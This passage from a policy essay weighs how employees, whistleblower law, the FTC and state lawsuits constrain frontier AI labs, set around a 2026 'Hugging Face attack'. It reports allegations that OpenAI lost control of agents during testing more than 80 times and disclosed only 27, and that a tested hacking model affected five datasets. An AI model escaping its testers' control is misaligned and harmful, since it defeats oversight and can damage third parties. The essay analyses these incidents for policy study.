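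A request to the government does not constrain a lab until the government acts. Employees have much more power when most of them threaten to leave together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned, and the board agreed to his return. Employees can therefore stop a leading developer from doing something, but in that case they overruled the board, whose job was to supervise the chief executive. Many also owned shares whose value depended on the company's success.

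Whistleblowers can act alone, so legal protection matters more for them. SB 53 gives its main protections to employees whose work involves managing safety risks. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualified. An engineer in another department who came across a dangerous test could have weaker protection, and contractors hired to test a model for faults lost the protection that an earlier draft had offered.

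Employees' leverage may not last either. If AI takes over most research at the labs, which the AI Futures Project expects could happen within a year or so, a walkout by researchers would do less damage. The letter's signatories asked for limits on automated research while the labs still needed their work.

### The Federal Trade Commission

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC wants documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and each subpoena is more than 50 pages long, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. It is investigating whether the companies treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, and it plans to make senior executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News.

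A subpoena forces a company to hand over information, which is more than SB 53 did after the Hugging Face attack, but it doesn't stop the company from doing anything. The FTC can obtain stronger orders, and has obtained them against smaller users of AI. In 2021 it made the photo app company Everalbum delete models trained on customers' pictures, and in 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. A similar order against a frontier lab would easily pass the test.

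However, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive act. It has to obtain an order and then show that the company broke it. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. In a four-year takeoff, a lab could treat the first order as a warning and never be fined for breaking it.

The FTC's independence is also doubtful. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which in October told all AI companies to report and fix incidents immediately. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of its models. The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI too, so the investigation doesn't look like simple retaliation against Anthropic, but a president who can direct the agency can also end the investigation.

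### Courts

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on June 1, 2026. Its attorney general treats ChatGPT as a defective product and names Altman personally. The suit includes ten claims, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, eight more states sued under consumer protection laws. They say ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

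California's suit, filed on November 16, goes further because it concerns how OpenAI develops models as well as what it sells. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. He says OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had been open about the problem and that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major lab has identified.

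Bonta is relying on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The penalty is up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be at most $400,000. If it counted every misleading message that reached a customer, the total could be far higher. California courts used a broad count against Johnson & Johnson, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 a violation.

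The court orders Bonta wants matter more than the money because they could restrict development directly. For example, a judge could forbid OpenAI from testing hacking models without specified isolation and monitoring. Such an order could take years to obtain, as the antitrust cases against Google and Meta took five years to reach judgment, and OpenAI would probably appeal it. A judge could issue a preliminary injunction sooner, but only if the state shows it is likely to win.

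So far, lawsuits have changed how companies treat customers more than how they build models. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of being sued in August 2025 by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was "encouraged" by the company's response. Character.AI, a smaller company that families had also sued, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The companies had not made these changes on their own, though they may have feared new laws as much as the courts.

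Copyright cases have become more expensive for AI developers but have not restricted them more. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The judge had already ruled that training on books the company had bought was lawful, so Anthropic paid for pirating the books and kept its models. The settlement equals about 17 days of Anthropic's early 2026 revenue.

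Some cases fail before a court considers the substance. Elon Musk claimed that OpenAI had taken his donations and then abandoned its nonprofit mission. In 2026 a jury decided he had sued too late, which cleared an obstacle to the company's planned public share sale, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026).

### What set off the response

Many of these checks grew stronger after changes that people could see. Data centres, for example, brought construction sites and higher electricity bills to particular towns. Electricity bills change slowly, but everyone in the area gets one each month showing what they owe.

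The Hugging Face attack did more to advance AI safety rules in California than the previous two years of debate. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and a year later he signed SB 53, which left out the earlier bill's strongest parts. In September 2026, two months after the attack, he ordered state agencies to write new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). OpenAI had asked the state in August to expand SB 53. On November 18 the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Such standards could let the state do more than require disclosure, but Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor will decide how much of the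 plan survives.

KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that in September Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, joined an Illinois legislator in asking AI companies for a voluntary safety pact rather than waiting for new laws. They called the attack a "warning shot". Their request for a voluntary pact suggests they could compel little under existing laws.

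The Hugging Face episode is a fair example for people who expect slow takeoff to help. The failure affected five datasets and killed no one. California already had an emergency office, a disclosure law and a vetoed bill to borrow from, and the state sued less than four months after OpenAI announced the attack. By contrast, the federal government waited eight years to challenge Meta's purchase of Instagram. In a takeoff lasting months, more capable models might have arrived before anyone had finished investigating the first ones.

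People who fear entrenchment can point out that voters reacted to data centers and utility bills, and officials to a hack, but the late changes to SB 53 drew no comparable reaction. One of those changes let the developer decide whether to tell the state about an attack like the one in July. Newsom's plan came two months after the hack and almost a year after the amendment that had kept the hack out of the state's reporting system.
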